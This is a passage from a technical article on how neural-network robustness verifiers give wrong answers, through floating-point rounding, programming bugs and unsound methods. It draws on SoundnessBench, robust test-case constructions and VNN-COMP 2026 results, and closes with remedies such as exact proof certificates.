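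Murray still found false certificates on three image classifiers, but only for ε between about 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6. At the usual values of ε, between 0.141 and 0.3, a search over ordinary 8-bit images found none. Murray then altered the networks to make their rounding errors far larger, which lowered their accuracy by less than two percentage points. On the altered MNIST network, the certifier approved 9,549 test images at ε = 0.3, and the search refuted 24 of these certificates. It refuted 204 certificates (2.5 percent) on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images, and 370 (7.9 percent) on CIFAR-10.

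For ordinarily trained networks, rounding therefore seems to matter mainly when the margin is extremely small. But a certifier that ignores rounding cannot distinguish these networks from ones altered to make rounding errors large.

### Programming errors

More precise arithmetic does not correct a mistake in a program's logic. Troxell and colleagues found both numerical and logical errors while testing verifiers on networks with known answers. When they set ε to 0.999 times the exact minimum distortion, several verifiers returned SAT for robust networks. They attribute these wrong answers mainly to numerical tolerances. Setting ε the same way in Case B would leave a lowest margin of 0.0017.

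They also tested networks with ε above the minimum distortion, and one popular verifier returned UNSAT for some of them. The cause was a bug in how it handled output conditions joined by "or". Robustness queries often use such conditions, because an adversarial example can give the highest score to any of the wrong classes. The developers have since fixed the bug.

### Testing solvers when the truth is unknown

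On most benchmarks, nobody knows the correct answer to a hard query. If one solver reports a proof and no attack finds an adversarial example, the proof may be right, or the attacks may have missed an example that exists.

SoundnessBench, whose networks hide adversarial examples from gradient attacks, tests for false proofs. Because the designers know that these examples exist, they can tell that an UNSAT verdict is false even if every attack fails. The version in VNN-COMP 2026 has 60 queries about a simple feedforward network and a residual network, some of them with hidden counterexamples. Both networks use only standard operations that most verifiers support. Ladner and colleagues report these results:

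| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples found | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |

CORA found none of the counterexamples but reported no false proofs, as one would expect of a sound verifier with a weak attack. α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer on the benchmark, which its own team had proposed. The penalty put α,β-CROWN behind Vibecheck, although it solved six more queries.

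Robust test cases reveal the opposite error, a false SAT verdict. They also show how well a solver proves difficult properties. Troxell and colleagues built 225 of them, using several constructions besides the concave margins described earlier:

- **Constant on the box.** The expression t + ReLU(α − x) + ReLU(x − β) equals t whenever x lies between α and β. Applying it to each input maps the whole perturbation set to a single point, so the rest of the network cannot change its answer, however large it is.
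- **Paired biases.** The difference ReLU(s + 0.5) − ReLU(s − 0.5) is never negative. But if s ranges from −1 to 1, a verifier that bounds the two terms separately gets a lower bound of −0.5. Adding many such differences to the correct class's score makes the bound very loose without making the network vulnerable.
- **Paired activations.** At least one ReLU in each pair is active at every permitted input. Each ReLU is unstable by itself, so a verifier has to take the relationship within the pair into account.
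- **Exact radius.** A mixed-integer program computes the minimum distortion, and ε is slightly smaller.

With a limit of ten minutes per query, the five verifiers gave these numbers of correct answers:

| Construction | α,β-CROWN | Marabou | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant on the box | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | not supported |
| Paired biases | 36 of 46 | 34 of 46 | 35 of 46 | 36 of 46 | 31 of 46 |
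| Paired activations | 13 of 14 | 2 of 14 | 6 of 14 | 14 of 14 | not supported |
| Exact radius | 19 of 31 | 19 of 31 | 27 of 31 | 19 of 31 | 24 of 31 |

The remaining queries include timeouts as well as wrong answers. No verifier was best on every construction.

Some of the supposedly known answers are less certain than others. The exact-radius cases depend on a mixed-integer solver, which has its own tolerances. For another construction, based on polynomial networks, Troxell and colleagues checked each case by searching for a decision boundary inside the box from 50 random starting points, but such a search can miss a boundary that exists. The first three constructions in the table have proofs that do not depend on a solver or a search.

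### Wrong and unsupported verdicts in VNN-COMP 2026

Eight of the 13 tools received penalties for wrong answers in the main track:

| Tool | Wrong answers | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, including 661 errors on sentence classifiers |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | Sentence classifiers (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 58 | Sentence classifiers (54), malware classifiers (2), ACAS Xu (1), control systems (1) |
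| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | Sheared digits (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generators |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |

Bright, n2v, NNV, PyRAT and Vibecheck received none.

These totals include missing counterexamples as well as false verdicts. Agate's developer, David Shriver, reports that a last-minute bug corrupted the counterexamples the tool submitted, so many of its SAT verdicts may have been correct. For the sentence classifiers, 418 of the 1,080 queries are robust and 662 have counterexamples. NeuralSAT proved 390 of the robust ones, so at most 28 of its 86 errors can be false alarms. In at least 58, a counterexample existed, and NeuralSAT either reported a proof or failed to supply a valid counterexample.

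A tool without penalties may still have given wrong answers, because the organisers can generally reject a proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, estimates the range of a network's outputs by sampling and optimisation. It reports UNSAT if the estimated range contains no violation, although the true range may be wider. Its developer describes these verdicts as unsound, but 204 of them earned points. NNV and n2v include a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

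In 2026 the organisers changed how they check counterexamples. They had previously allowed small violations of the constraints, which could turn a robust query into a vulnerable one. If b = 0.00001 in the example network, the lowest margin on the square is also 0.00001, so the network is robust. But with an input tolerance of 0.0001, a tool could submit (1.0001, 1.0001), where the margin is −0.00014. One tool's proof and another tool's counterexample could both count as correct.

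Ladner and colleagues now require a counterexample to satisfy the input constraints exactly. They run the network on the counterexample in a specified version of ONNX Runtime and check the outputs. If the outputs miss the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the counterexample cannot refute another tool's proof. ONNX Runtime also rounds, so a counterexample very close to the boundary might pass on one system and fail on another.

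### Remedies and their costs

Certificates like Marabou's let a separate program check an UNSAT verdict. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) describes certificates that use fractions, so they can be checked in exact arithmetic. For each part of the search, the certificate gives a non-negative multiplier for each constraint. The checker multiplies each constraint by its multiplier and adds the results. If all the variables cancel and leave an impossible statement such as 0 ≤ −0.2, that part contains no adversarial example.

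For Case B, we can write out the whole proof. The second column assumes that the margin is at most zero, and the third lists the limits of the square to add:

| Active units | Assumption | Limits to add | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| h3 | 0.5·x1 ≤ −1.2 | 0.5 × (−x1 ≤ 1) | 0 ≤ −0.7 |
| h1, h3 | −0.5·x1 − x2 ≤ −1.7 | 0.5 × (x1 ≤ 1) and x2 ≤ 1 | 0 ≤ −0.2 |
| h2, h3 | −0.5·x1 + x2 ≤ −1.7 | 0.5 × (x1 ≤ 1) and −x2 ≤ 1 | 0 ≤ −0.2 |
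| h1, h2, h3 | −1.5·x1 ≤ −2.2 | 1.5 × (x1 ≤ 1) | 0 ≤ −0.7 |

The checker must also confirm that these patterns cover the whole square, which they do because h3 is always active there. The check does not depend on how the solver found the multipliers. Gokavarapu proves that a contradiction in a linear system with d variables never needs more than d + 1 non-zero multipliers. Similar certificates can justify each tighter bound or cutting plane that the solver derives.

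The main drawback is the number of parts, which exceeded a million in Marabou's certificates for ACAS Xu. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory UNSAT proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

An exact certificate rules out errors in the solver's search, but it applies to the network as computed in real arithmetic. The guarantee would cover a running network only if that network also computed exactly. Jia and Rinard knew of no deep-learning library that supported exact arithmetic. They also expected exact mixed-integer solving to be too slow, and noted that the neuron bounds in the encoding would have to be exact too.

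Sound floating-point verification instead allows for rounding. It rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, and adds the largest error the network's own calculations could make. In the example with a margin of 0.00000008, such a verifier would return "unknown" because the possible error is larger than the margin. It is therefore incomplete for margins close to zero. The proof also applies only to implementations whose error stays within the assumed limit, so switching to the Winograd algorithm or a lower-precision format could invalidate it.

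Some methods can allow for rounding with little loss. Murray's sound version of the certifier for fully connected ReLU networks takes milliseconds per input, and allowing for rounding lost few certificates on most of the tested networks. The loss was larger on CIFAR-10, but measuring the network's rounding errors before deployment recovered most of the lost certificates. ERAN, an earlier verifier that also allows for rounding, lost most of its certificates on most of the networks in single precision. Murray's certifier is still incomplete, and its theory does not cover activation functions that introduce rounding of their own, such as the sigmoid.

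Another option is to change the network so that all weights and activations are multiples of fixed steps. The exact result of each multiplication is then a multiple of the product of those steps. If this product is 0.01 and the total rounding error is always below 0.004, rounding the output to the nearest multiple of 0.01 removes the error. But this restricts the network, and when Jia and Rinard wrote, researchers had studied robust training and verification much less for such networks than for ordinary ones.

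Jia and Rinard warn that leaving a margin of safety, such as proving robustness for ε = 0.1 but claiming it only for 0.09999, guarantees nothing without a proven limit on the errors.

A successful gradient attack needs none of these safeguards. Even if the attack has rounding errors or bugs, one can verify its result by checking that the input lies in the perturbation set and running the deployed network on it once. The same check works for a complete solver's SAT verdict. The check has to use the deployed implementation, since another implementation may classify a borderline input correctly. An UNSAT verdict covers every input in the perturbation set, so no single run can confirm it.
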